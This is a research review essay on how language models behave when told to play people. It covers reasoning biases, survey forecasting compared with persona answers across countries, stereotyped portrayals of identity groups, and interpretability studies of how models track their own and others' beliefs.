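Older models mostly made errors that people don't typically make. For *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (early 2024), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, twelve classic reasoning tasks ten times each. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake most often, in 21.7% of its answers, but about 44% of its answers were wrong in some other way. GPT-4 made the typical human mistake in 4.2% of its answers. The same model often gave different answers to the same task.

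### Motivated reasoning without anyone to be

Motivated reasoning means judging information to reach a conclusion one already wants, such as one's own party's position. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models without giving them a persona. The paper calls these models "base" models, but most were ordinary assistants with the usual further training.

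One of the original experiments asked people about an American energy law from 2007. Some participants learned they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which made them agree more with their party. Others learned they would have to justify their opinion, which encourages accuracy. The other experiments, on topics such as oil drilling and tax cuts, used political cues, arguments of different strengths or warnings about politicised science.

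Pate and colleagues generated 3,574 responses and checked whether the models' average opinions rose and fell across the conditions the way people's had. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The models gave enough answers for 22 comparisons, and only three of the correlations were significantly positive. The highest was 0.53.

The models were also less consistent than people. In both experiments that asked for ratings of the arguments, people's opinions closely followed how strong they found each side's arguments, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. No model's correlation was as high as the human one in either experiment. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers to be included in all four replications, and whether a model gave an opinion often depended on the cues in the prompt.

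These results are evidence against the idea that the wording of a prompt alone can produce motivated reasoning in models. They are weaker evidence about the bias itself, because the manipulation assumes that the participant belongs to a party. When the prompt says the participant will have to justify its affiliation, an assistant with no party has no affiliation to justify. The researchers compared the models with Democrats, on the grounds that most models lean left, but giving slightly left-leaning answers isn't the same as belonging to a party.

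In a further test, Pate and colleagues gave some of the models demographic personas for the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, but the answers still didn't follow the human pattern. They also cite earlier research in which models with political personas did show human-like motivated reasoning. The two findings are compatible if the effect requires an identity that gives the person a stake in the question, as party identity does and age or gender usually doesn't.

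### Expecting people to be sensible

A model can also assume people are less biased than they are. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2025) state this finding in their title, *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. According to Pilli and Nallur, the tasks included choosing between risky options and inferring what someone prefers.

A model that predicts from descriptions could make both this error and GPT-4.1's error of exaggerating framing effects, though the two may seem to conflict. Textbooks describe the tunnel problem as a demonstration of bias and tend to report what the majority does, so a model might give the majority's answer nearly every time. An ordinary gamble isn't labeled this way, so the model might assume that people work out the odds.

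The investment problem may be an example. The high-risk company has an expected return of 28%, compared with 9% for the moderate-risk one, so a simple calculation favours it. In the companion study, GPT-4.1 matched only 28% of people's choices on this problem when it saw the problem alone. It matched 62% when it was also given a role and demographics, and 76% when the earlier chat was added. Perhaps the model chose by expected return when it answered for itself and became more cautious when it played a participant. If so, the role changed its choice, but not necessarily its view of which investment is better.

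A role can also specify an age or a profession. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski and colleagues (2023) told models to act as children of different ages in a game where they repeatedly chose between uncertain rewards. How much the models explored changed with the pretended age, much as it does in real children. Models playing experts in a field also answered questions about it better than models playing experts in other fields. The childlike choices presumably come from what the models have learned about children, but that doesn't settle how much the role changes their reasoning.

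### Three explanations and the tests that would separate them

A model playing a person may give a biased answer for one of three reasons. It may already have the bias, from its training text or from later training, and would show it without the role. It may use what it has learned about the bias in people to produce a biased answer on request. The third possibility, and the only one in which the model adopts the role's bias, is that the role changes its reasoning, so that it weighs the options differently and makes related mistakes that nobody asked for.

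To tell whether a model already has a bias or is applying knowledge of it on request, researchers could write a new problem with the same structure as the original, leave out any mention of a study or a human participant, and ask for the best decision. A bias the model already has should still appear, while an answer drawn from textbook knowledge should largely disappear. Kraishan's scenarios come closest to this test, and only anchoring reliably appeared in them.

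Giving a model the same new problem with and without the role can help show whether the role changed its bias or the bias was already there. If the bias is equally strong both times, the role added nothing. In the companion study, removing the demographic details left GPT-4.1's agreement with people about the same under the milder prompts, which suggests that those details added little. The investment result makes it harder to rule out an effect from the instruction to be a participant.

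A model that applies its knowledge of human biases on request is hardest to distinguish from one whose reasoning has changed, because both show the bias only after the prompt assigns the role. It would help to test an invented bias, such as by saying in the prompt that people strongly prefer whichever option has the longer name, which is probably false. If the model then favours long names as readily as it favours the status quo, it can produce a bias from a description alone.

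A side task would test more directly whether the role has changed the model's reasoning. After the model makes its choice as a participant who inherited the moderate-risk shares, the researcher could ask it for the expected return of both investments, for use in a separate report. A model that only applies its knowledge of people should keep the shares and still report 9% and 28%. If the role has changed its reasoning, the figures might shift in favour of the inherited shares. Neither of Pilli and Nallur's studies included such a task, so their results can show that a model chooses as people do, but not that it judges the options as they do.

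## Predicting a person's answer compared with answering as that person

Asking a model for the expected return on both investments would help separate the information it has from the answers it gives in a role. Researchers make a simpler comparison of this kind by asking a model the same question twice, first telling it to answer as a certain person and then using a forecasting prompt, which asks how such a person would answer. If the answer in the role reflected only the model's information about such people, the two answers would match.

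### Survey questions asked four ways

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, made this comparison with the World Values Survey, a large international survey of moral, religious and political views. They took 101 questions from the 2017–2022 round and used 13 countries, including Jordan, India, Kenya and Canada. They put each question to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in a language of the country's own interviews. Each question had four versions, which for Kenya were:

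- the plain question, with no country named
- the question with "I am from Kenya", which describes the user
- the question with "Answer as if you are from Kenya", a persona prompt
- the question with "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?", a forecasting prompt

The model's answer to the plain question in English is the no-persona baseline, $B$. If $R$ is its answer to another version, $H$ is the spread of answers that real respondents gave, and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1, then

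$$\text{directional alignment} = d(B,H) - d(R,H)$$

$$\text{shift magnitude} = d(R,B)$$

Alignment is positive when the prompt moves the model's answer closer to the answers of the country's people. Shift magnitude is how far the answer moves from the baseline in any direction.

GPT-5.4's baseline answers were on average 0.343 away from the human ones. Its forecasts were 0.270 away, so their alignment, the reduction in that distance, was 0.073, compared with 0.031 for the persona prompt. The forecasts also differed more from the baseline than the persona answers did, by 0.261 compared with 0.193.

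| Model | Shift: user's country | Shift: persona | Shift: forecast | Alignment: user's country | Alignment: persona | Alignment: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.261 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.209 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 | 0.216 | 0.255 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

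Forecasting produced a larger shift than role-playing in all four models and better alignment in three. GPT-5.4 and Gemini forecast better than they role-played for all 13 countries, Qwen for 11, and Claude for seven, which is about what chance would give. Claude's average alignment was the same with both methods. Gemini's result is less secure than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting prompts and 86% of the persona prompts, so its two scores cover somewhat different questions.

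Even GPT-5.4's forecasts reduced the original distance by only about a fifth. They could not have reduced it to zero, because each model gave a single answer and the target was a spread of answers. If 70% of people in a country answer yes to a question, the best single answer is still 0.3 away from that spread.

The forecasts were most successful where a country differs from the model's default in a well-known way. GPT-5.4 gained most on questions about religion and science (0.187), and three of the four models did best on Jordan. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust among Indians than they report, and it missed the unusually high trust among Chinese respondents. Every model did poorly on Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's forecasts for these countries were further from real respondents' answers than its baseline answers were.

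Wedgwood and colleagues also tested some small models built for particular languages, and two of these did worse at forecasting than at role-play. Alignment fell from 0.020 with the persona prompt to 0.010 with the forecast for the Russian YandexGPT-5-Lite, and from 0.004 to −0.022 for the Arabic model Jais. Forecasting probably helps only a model that knows enough about the country to forecast well.

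### How much of the model stays in the role

If GPT-5.4 can predict Kenyans' answers better than it can answer as a Kenyan, it has knowledge that it doesn't fully use in the role. A natural explanation is that a persona answer mixes the model's own default answer with its idea of how the person would answer.

If the persona prompt produced the forecast's answer on some share of the questions and the default answer on the rest, its shift and alignment should both be that share of the forecast's. In a rough check using the published averages for GPT-5.4, the persona prompt's shift is 74% of the forecast's and its alignment is 42% of the forecast's, so the two shares don't match.

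Translation may account for the mismatch. The baseline is always the English answer, and asking the plain question in the local language moved GPT-5.4's answer by 0.137 without bringing it any closer to people's answers. Measured from the local-language answer instead, the shares are about 45% and 46% for GPT-5.4, 80% and 75% for Gemini, and 69% and 79% for Qwen. Distances don't strictly subtract like this, and the plain questions had a slightly different human target, but the shares are roughly what a mixture would produce.

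Another explanation is that the scoring favours forecasts. Suppose 70% of a country says yes to a question. A model that always predicts "yes" is 0.3 away from the population. A model that plays a different citizen each time, and says yes in 70% of its answers, is on average $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ away, even though its answers match the country's split exactly. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per prompt, so their data can't show how much the personas' answers varied. Other evidence suggests they vary too little for the scoring to matter much. When Lutz and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer survey questions in persona, it gave a single option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases.

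The persona prompt is also ambiguous. "Answer as if you are from Kenya" could mean "answer as a typical Kenyan" or "imagine yourself born in Kenya but otherwise unchanged". On the second reading, a mixture follows the prompt correctly.

Using fictional characters avoids the problem of scoring one answer against a population. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas, such as a doctor's decision about a kidney transplant when one of the patients is a close friend. Each came with descriptions of a person, always named "Character A", whose values favour or oppose an action. The model judged whether Character A would find the action acceptable, and the description determined the right answer. People who did not know the intended answers agreed with one another almost perfectly.

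Models did significantly worse when Lee and colleagues put the question in the first person instead of asking about Character A. The character had no gender, ethnicity or nationality, so stereotypes about a group can't explain the drop. But when the description favoured safety over self-esteem, models did better in the first person. Lee and colleagues suggest that training had already given the models a strong preference for safety, and that the first person brought it out. This is what we would expect if the answers mix the model's own view with the character's, since adding more of the model's view should help whenever the character shares it.

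Even when a question is in the third person, some models' predictions can still partly reflect their own preferences. In a separate analysis using third-person questions, Lee and colleagues measured which of two values each model favoured with no character description, and how far a description could move it towards either value, as a share of the distance available. The more a model favoured one value, the harder it was to steer towards the other (a correlation of −0.243). The relationship was much stronger in the Qwen and Llama models, at −0.629 and −0.547, and was not significant in Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5.

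*ANIMASK* (2026) describes a similar mixture in stories. The researchers had models play characters from books and scripts, then removed the persona at each decision to see what the model would choose without it. The models followed their personas largely because they would have made the same choices anyway. In one choice out of six, the model kept to its more cautious default where the character would have pressed on.

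This mixing is the reverse of leakage, because the model's own view affects the persona's answers. The survey results don't show whether leakage also happened. Wedgwood and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of national populations, but how closely a model imitates Kenyans doesn't show whether it keeps any of the imitation afterwards. They did not give the models a side task, challenge them, or question them after the role had ended.

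### Prompts that only look like forecasts

Lutz and colleagues found almost no benefit from using the third person, which seems to contradict the survey results. They tested five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. In the self-descriptions, they counted marked words, which occur significantly more often for one group than for a reference group of White or male personas. These included "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas and "faith" for Middle Eastern ones.

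The interview format significantly reduced the differences between groups in the number of marked words in all five models. Changing "You are a Hispanic woman" to "Think of a Hispanic woman" had no significant effect in any of them. On survey questions, the best model's answers were on average 0.14 away from those of real Americans with either wording and 0.12 away in an interview. Random answers would have been 0.25 away.

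This is probably because the third-person prompts in Lutz and colleagues' study still had the model write as the persona, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues asked it to predict the person's answer. Neither study compared the two methods, so we don't know which is better.

Researchers often combine role-play and prediction in the same prompt. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt asks the model to predict how a described person would answer. The user message then says "You are a survey respondent", asks "What is your answer", and finally requests a prediction again. Results from this prompt can't count as evidence for either method alone.

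The study by Wedgwood and colleagues has a smaller version of the same problem. All its prompts, including the forecasts, end by telling the model that if it is unsure, it should choose the option that "best matches your view". This instruction is wrong for a forecast and may have pulled some predictions back towards the model's default, in which case the advantage of forecasting is larger than it looks. It might also have hidden an advantage in Claude, but checking this would require a test without the instruction.

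Predicting a person's answer can also introduce its own error. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used discussions from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and publicly mark replies that change their view. Eight models read a post and a reply. They either played the post's author and said whether the reply had changed their mind, or predicted as observers whether it had changed the author's mind.

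When the eight models played the author, their judgments barely agreed with those of the real authors. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. As observers, all eight were harder to persuade, whether or not they had been too easy to persuade as authors. This shift should correct some of the mistakes of a model that gives in too easily, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which as the author wrongly accepted a failed argument in 37.6% of its judgments and wrongly rejected a successful one in 8.0%. It would tend to make GLM-4.7 less accurate, because that model already rejected too many successful arguments.

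### How outsiders' ideas get into a persona's answers

Comparing a persona's answers with the World Values Survey shows whether its opinions match a country's, but a persona can give a matching opinion and still explain it as an outsider would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, using 3,200 people and 16 identities. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which set of answers the models' persona answers resembled more.

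The study used four models from 2023, including GPT-4, and six measures of similarity, based on shared words, similar meanings or a rating of each answer. This gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question of what it is like to be a member of the group in America. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of these comparisons when playing a White person, 18 when playing a person with impaired vision and 16 when playing a non-binary person. Two questions about politics gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the models' answers were closer to the imitations in 32 for a non-binary person, 27 for a person with impaired vision and 15 for a White person.

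These counts show how consistent the effect is but not how large. The six measures also score the same answers, so they are not independent evidence. In one example, GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Sighted people may suppose that blindness shapes a person's view of immigration in this way. This is the same kind of mistake as the disabled persona's refusal to answer exam questions, since both treat the disability as central to a subject that has little to do with it.

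Wang and colleagues trace the error to the training text. People seldom state their race or disability when they write about something else, so a phrase such as "a blind person" appears mostly in text about blind people, much of it by sighted authors. A prompt that names the identity makes the model draw on this text. White people in particular rarely mention their own race, leaving others to do so. A persona's answer can therefore show a stereotype bias without any change in how the model reasons, because the model is predicting from text written by people outside the group.

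If this explanation is right, a prompt that implies the identity without naming it should work better. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, and the answers often moved closer to those of real Black participants, with some exceptions. White names helped less. Lutz and colleagues also found fewer stereotypes when they used surnames, although some surnames common among Black Americans led the models to describe people living in France. An interview may help for a related reason, because the identity is then one answer among several instead of the subject of the request.

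The models also portrayed members of a group as too similar. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. The models often described non-binary people as struggling to have their pronouns respected, while one real participant explained that they use both "he" and "they". Making the word choices more random did not solve this, because GPT-4's text became incoherent before its meanings varied as much as people's.

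These four models are old, but later models have had similar faults. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with human-written responses, and found that the models overemphasized race and used too much culturally coded language.

Predicting a person's answer doesn't remove the source of the error, because the prediction relies on the same text about the group. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compared five open models with 193 people on stereotypes about 50 identity groups and found that the models' responses differed systematically from people's. Outsiders' writing may still be good enough for some purposes. Many authors outside Jordan have written accurately that most Jordanians are religious, which is enough for a model to predict an answer about the importance of God. But far fewer sighted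 authors can describe what a blind person thinks about on an ordinary day.

### When a forecast can replace the role

A forecast is usually better than role-play for learning how a group would answer a fixed question. If the group is divided, asking the model for percentages is better still. If 70% of people favour a policy and a model plays 100 of them, each persona may give the majority answer, and the simulated poll will show 100% support. Llama-3.3-70B came close to this in the survey test by Lutz and colleagues. It usually identified the majority opinion, but its answers were so concentrated that they matched the human distribution worse than random answers would. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models described a group's distribution of opinions better than they simulated it.

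The percentages a model states may still conflict with the ones its answers imply. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines cases where the two disagree even about which answer is most popular. Only data from real people can show which set to trust, and such data are often missing for the groups researchers most want to simulate. Hospitals test their documents mainly to learn about groups whose members respond differently from one another. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, which tested whether models could stand in for patients, reports that the simulation was most reliable for groups whose members all responded alike.

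A forecast can't replace a role when the user needs somebody to talk to. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) distinguishes role-play, which requires a character who stays consistent over a long exchange, from a simulated survey, which requires one answer predicted from a profile. A medical student practising how to deliver bad news needs a patient who reacts, so a percentage would be no use. A researcher could ask the model to predict the patient's every sentence, but this would produce the same kind of script as role-play, and the two methods would mostly stop differing. The researcher could still ask for a separate forecast of the patient's main decisions and check the role-play against it.

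Some human judgments depend on which side of an event a person is on. In *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) had 48 Chinese students read about everyday acts of help from the side of either the helper or the person helped. The students rated the gratitude 0.756 points higher from the side of the person helped. Twelve models read the same texts, and for 11 of them the difference was credibly smaller than for the students. The researchers then tried role-play, adding a sentence that gave the model an identity. This increased the difference by 0.10 points on average, less than a quarter of the models' 0.44-point shortfall.

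## How identities and other people's beliefs act inside the network

With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can trace how a word such as "Asian" or a phrase such as "James believes" affects the calculation that produces an answer, which the answer alone can't show. They can then check whether the model stores someone else's belief separately from its own information, and where the two get mixed up.

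### Layers, heads and patches

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, then revises the lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings over a weighted mixture of their contents. A head "attends" to the word "Asian" if it gives that word a large weight. The MLP transforms the list at each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final token to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and tokens with higher logits are more probable.

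Activation patching tests what one of these components contributes. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and saves an internal value from the first run. The researcher then reruns the second prompt, replacing the corresponding value with the saved one. If the answer changes, the value carries information that affects the answer.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used this method on Llama-3-70B in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. Asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla goes first and the drinks are different, so the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the final token's values from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

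Copying from a layer after the 56th changed the answer to "tea", so the copied values already contained the answer. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong for the first story and doesn't appear in the second. Those values must have represented something like "the drink mentioned first", which is beer in the first story and tea in the second.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model labels characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance. It stores the labels of the character and the container with the drink, then uses them to look up the drink when asked about that character. This keeps Bob's and Carla's beliefs in separate places. The researchers used only 80 examples per experiment, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results don't show what happens when a model confuses two characters.

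### Tracing a one-word persona

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) applied patching to persona prompts. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with 16 layers, and repeated part of the analysis on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each persona prompt had the form "You are a [adjective] student". The 16 adjectives named races or nationalities ("Asian", "British"), colours ("White", "Black"), strengths ("good", "sharp") and weaknesses ("bad", "dumb"). The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful assistant."

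The models answered about 14,000 MMLU questions. Each prompt ended with "The best answer is", so the next token had to be the answer's letter. The models could not abstain or write out reasoning in character, the most visible effects of the personas in the 2023 exam study.

On average, the personas with negative adjectives gave the right letter a probability 0.27 percentage points lower than those with positive adjectives did. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. The race and colour personas showed no consistent pattern.

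For patching, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of personas. For each pair, they kept only the questions that the first persona answered correctly and the second answered incorrectly. They then copied values from the first persona's run into the second's and measured how far the patch moved the model towards the right answer:

$$\Delta_r = \Delta l_{\text{correct}} - \overline{\Delta l}$$

Here $\Delta l$ is the change in an option's logit, and the bar is the average over all four options. If a patch raises the right option's logit by 0.4 and doesn't change the other three, the average change is 0.1 and $\Delta_r$ is 0.3. Because of the subtraction, a patch that raises all four logits equally scores zero.

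Across the ten pairs, the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention heads in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. In the first MLP, patching only the position of the identity word had almost the same effect as patching every position. The effect of patching that position faded quickly in later MLPs. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the output, so they must act through later components. Poonia and Jain infer that the first layers build a representation of the identity word and that attention heads in the middle layers carry it to where the model forms its answer.

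The first half of this finding is unsurprising. The two prompts usually differed by a single word, so patching an early layer at that word's position is nearly the same as replacing the word. The middle layers are more informative because they indicate where the identity begins to affect the choice of answer.

The researchers then picked out the 12 attention heads in the 1B model with the strongest effects. Five of these consistently gave more attention to racial identities than to other identities, and three of the five often attended to colours as well. One head attended specifically to colours, and another gave more attention to the words for good and bad students. When the researchers replaced the early MLP output for a racial identity with the output for "good", the racial-identity heads gave the identity word much less attention. This supports the proposed route from the early MLPs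 to the middle heads.

Poonia and Jain suggest that developers could reduce bias by adjusting or disabling such heads. But a head that attends to words about race may just help the model process those words, which is also necessary when a history question mentions race. Since the racial personas had no consistent effect on the answers, the study doesn't show that these heads encode a stereotype.

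The paper doesn't report what share of the accuracy difference the patched components explain, and that difference is very small. The table uses the paper's counts for the 1B model.

| Pair of personas | Only the first was right | Only the second was right |
|---|---|---|
| Good student, bad student | 272 | 245 |
| Good student, sharp student | 71 | 72 |
| Dumb student, bad student | 237 | 255 |
| White student, Black student | 188 | 157 |
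| Helpful assistant, White student | 300 | 246 |

The model got 50.6% of the questions right as a good student and 50.4% as a bad student. On 517 questions, only one of the two students was right, and chance alone would divide those questions between them at least as unevenly about one time in four. Switching between "bad" and "dumb", which mean nearly the same thing for a student, changed whether the answer was right on almost as many questions. Most of these changes probably happened where two answers were nearly tied, so a different word was enough to change the model's choice.

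The choice of questions also weakens one of the paper's arguments. Patching values from the helpful assistant into the White student's run improved the answers, which Poonia and Jain take as a sign that the patched components had introduced a bias. But they tested only the 300 questions that the assistant got right and the White student got wrong, so moving the model towards the assistant's answers could only help. The same patch would presumably worsen the answers to the 246 questions where the White student did better. The experiment traces how an identity word influences the answer, but it doesn't explain the large losses of 2023.

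### Two kinds of interference

The identity words in that experiment didn't state any belief. Other experiments present a model with someone else's false belief but don't assign the model a role, so they can test whether the belief affects the model even when nobody has asked the model to adopt it.

Psychologists distinguish two errors people make when their view conflicts with someone else's. In altercentric interference, the other person's belief or view distorts people's own answers about reality. In egocentric interference, people's own knowledge distorts their account of what the other person believes or sees.

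A common test shows participants a scene with dots and a human figure, or avatar, that may see a different number of dots than they do. *EEG correlates of egocentric and altercentric biases in forensic cases* describes altercentric interference, in which people take longer to report how many dots they themselves see when the avatar sees a different number. In egocentric interference, people are slower or less accurate at reporting what the avatar sees when it differs from their own view. Egocentric interference also extends to opinions. People overestimate how far others share theirs, according to the review *It's Not You, It's Me*.

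Altercentric interference might have a simpler cause than people automatically keeping track of other minds. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, developed a more sensitive measure and found both kinds of interference, each equally strong in social and non-social conditions. Competing information may therefore be enough to distort an answer, even if it isn't anyone's belief. Similarly, the words "Los Angeles" in a prompt might affect a language model's answer whether or not the prompt attributes them to somebody.

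### Separate heads for facts and for other people's beliefs

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of interference in language models. Mechanist is an AI system built on Claude Opus 4.7 that proposes hypotheses about other models and runs the experiments itself, after people have set the aims. The paper uses "belief" to mean a model's internal representation or expressed acceptance of a statement as true, and makes no claim about consciousness.

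The experiment used three kinds of question. The first asked for a fact, such as where the 2026 World Cup final was held (New Jersey). The second began "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles", then asked where it was held "in reality". The third repeated James's belief and asked where James thinks it was held. Answering "Los Angeles" to the second question resembles altercentric interference, and answering "New Jersey" to the third resembles egocentric interference. For the open models, the test compared only the probabilities of the fact and the false belief.

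Mechanist ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B, a small research model, by how sensitive the right answer's score was to each head's weights. It then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero, a test called ablation.

Ablating one head in layer 4 cut accuracy on questions about James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about reality fell only from about 78% to 71%. Ablating three other heads, in layers 7, 9 and 12, cut accuracy on reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. With only two possible answers, 21% is well below chance, so without these heads the model usually gave James's false belief as the fact.

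These effects appear to be specific to the chosen heads. Ablating random heads or random weights changed little, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely declined. Mechanist also found heads with similar functions in OLMo and Qwen models.

It then tried strengthening the heads instead of removing them. A small classifier read the model's internal activations and estimated which kind of question it was facing. The system multiplied the output of the matching heads by

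$$\alpha = 1 + p\,(\alpha_{\max} - 1)$$

where $p$ is the classifier's probability for that kind of question and $\alpha_{\max}$ is the largest multiplier allowed. With a probability of 90% and a maximum of 3, for example, the heads' output would be 2.8 times as strong. If the question seemed to be a plain request for a fact, the system left the model alone.

In one example, James falsely believes that antibiotics treat malaria. When the question was about reality, strengthening the reality heads helped the model recover the correct treatment. In another, the speaker falsely believes that hydrogen has atomic number 3. When the prompt asked what the speaker thinks, the model gave the true number, 1. Strengthening the belief head changed its answer to 3.

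Wang and colleagues tested the method on 149 facts that Mechanist had not used to find the heads or train the classifier, including facts from medicine and chemistry. The intervention raised accuracy by a net 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. It made fewer than 2% of the previously correct answers wrong. Telling the model in the prompt which viewpoint to answer from raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points.

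The largest gain came from the 410M model, where Mechanist had failed to isolate separate heads for the two tasks. Strengthening heads can therefore improve the answers even when the tasks are not cleanly divided between heads, so the gains are weaker evidence for separate heads than the ablations are.

The wording of the questions allows simpler explanations of what the heads do. To report James's belief, the model only has to repeat the place that the prompt just linked with him. In the questions about reality, the belief is always false, so a model could get them right by treating "in reality" as a signal to choose the other answer. Some of the scores suggest this happens. Pythia-2.8B got 99.4% of the facts right after reading a false belief but only 96.0% when asked for the fact directly.

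Adding true beliefs would test this. If James correctly believes that the final was held in New Jersey, a model that simply rejects whatever he believes will get the question about reality wrong. Replacing James with a neutral source of the same words, much like the non-social condition in the human experiment, would show whether the interference depends on a believer. Even on the simplest reading, though, Pythia-1B relies on different attention heads to repeat the prompt and to override it.

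### Self and other in earlier work

The idea that models represent different viewpoints separately is older than Mechanist. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, both long outdated, using short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head. One classifier predicted whether a statement about the milk was true in the story, and another predicted whether Noor would believe it. In Mistral, many heads contained enough information for the first task. On the second, classifiers for most heads did no better than chance, but those for a small group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads contained information about both viewpoints.

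A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also pushed the heads' output in the direction that stood for "Noor believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on stories with a false belief rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on stories with a true belief fell from 95% to 85%. Pushing in random directions made almost no difference.

In Mistral, the share of stories answered correctly in both versions rose from 31% to 58%, so the model got better at telling the viewpoints apart. In DeepSeek, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share correct in both versions barely changed, from 37% to 38%. The intervention seems mainly to have made DeepSeek attribute false beliefs more often, whether or not the character had one.

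"Self" is also a loose label for one side of this comparison. Zhu and colleagues treat an all-knowing reader's viewpoint as the model's own, but the model had no beliefs about the events in a story about Noor before reading it. The Mechanist questions come closer to the model's own information because they use facts it learned during training.

### Beliefs kept apart and still mixed

A model can have separate information about two viewpoints and still combine them in its answer. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) reports this in OLMo2 13B. In one of the paper's stories, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Marta must know it is in the fridge, but when the text continued "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to favour the garage.

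The model leaned more towards the garage when David had missed the move than when he had watched it, so his mistaken belief apparently influenced the answer about Marta. The word "thinks" had a larger effect, perhaps because people often use it for beliefs that turn out to be false. The model was much better at saying where the object really was, so losing track of the object doesn't fully explain these errors.

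Some of the leakage in persona experiments could arise in the same way. A model playing someone who denies a fact may still have the fact available but answer with the character's view when the question calls for its own. It would then have mixed up the two views without adopting the false one, and a clearer instruction about whose view to give might correct the wrong answer. When Lei and colleagues told agents to play their personas but judge facts objectively, favouritism towards similar peers fell substantially, which fits this explanation.

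More capable models seem to make fewer of these errors, at least on short questions. The table shows accuracy on the three kinds of Mechanist question.

| Model | Fact alone | Fact after James's false belief | James's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 92.5% | 78.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95.2% | 100% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99.6% | 54.9% |
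| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 69.3% |

The last three models almost never gave James's false belief as fact, but they often gave the fact when asked what he believed. This egocentric interference resembles the survey results in which a model's default views influenced its answers when it played a Kenyan or a Jordanian. The comparison with the open models is rough, because the closed ones took a separate multiple-choice test on facts they had already answered correctly. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the closed models' attention heads, so these results don't show how the interference arises.

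The internal evidence comes mostly from much smaller models, and the clear division between heads may not hold in larger ones. In Pythia-1B, three heads were enough to account for most of the correct answers about reality, but in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, Mechanist had to use a group of 25. Prakash and colleagues studied a model with 405 billion parameters, but they used two-character stories built from a template. Real conversations rarely mark a belief as clearly as "James believes", and a persona prompt usually leaves the model to fill in what the person believes.

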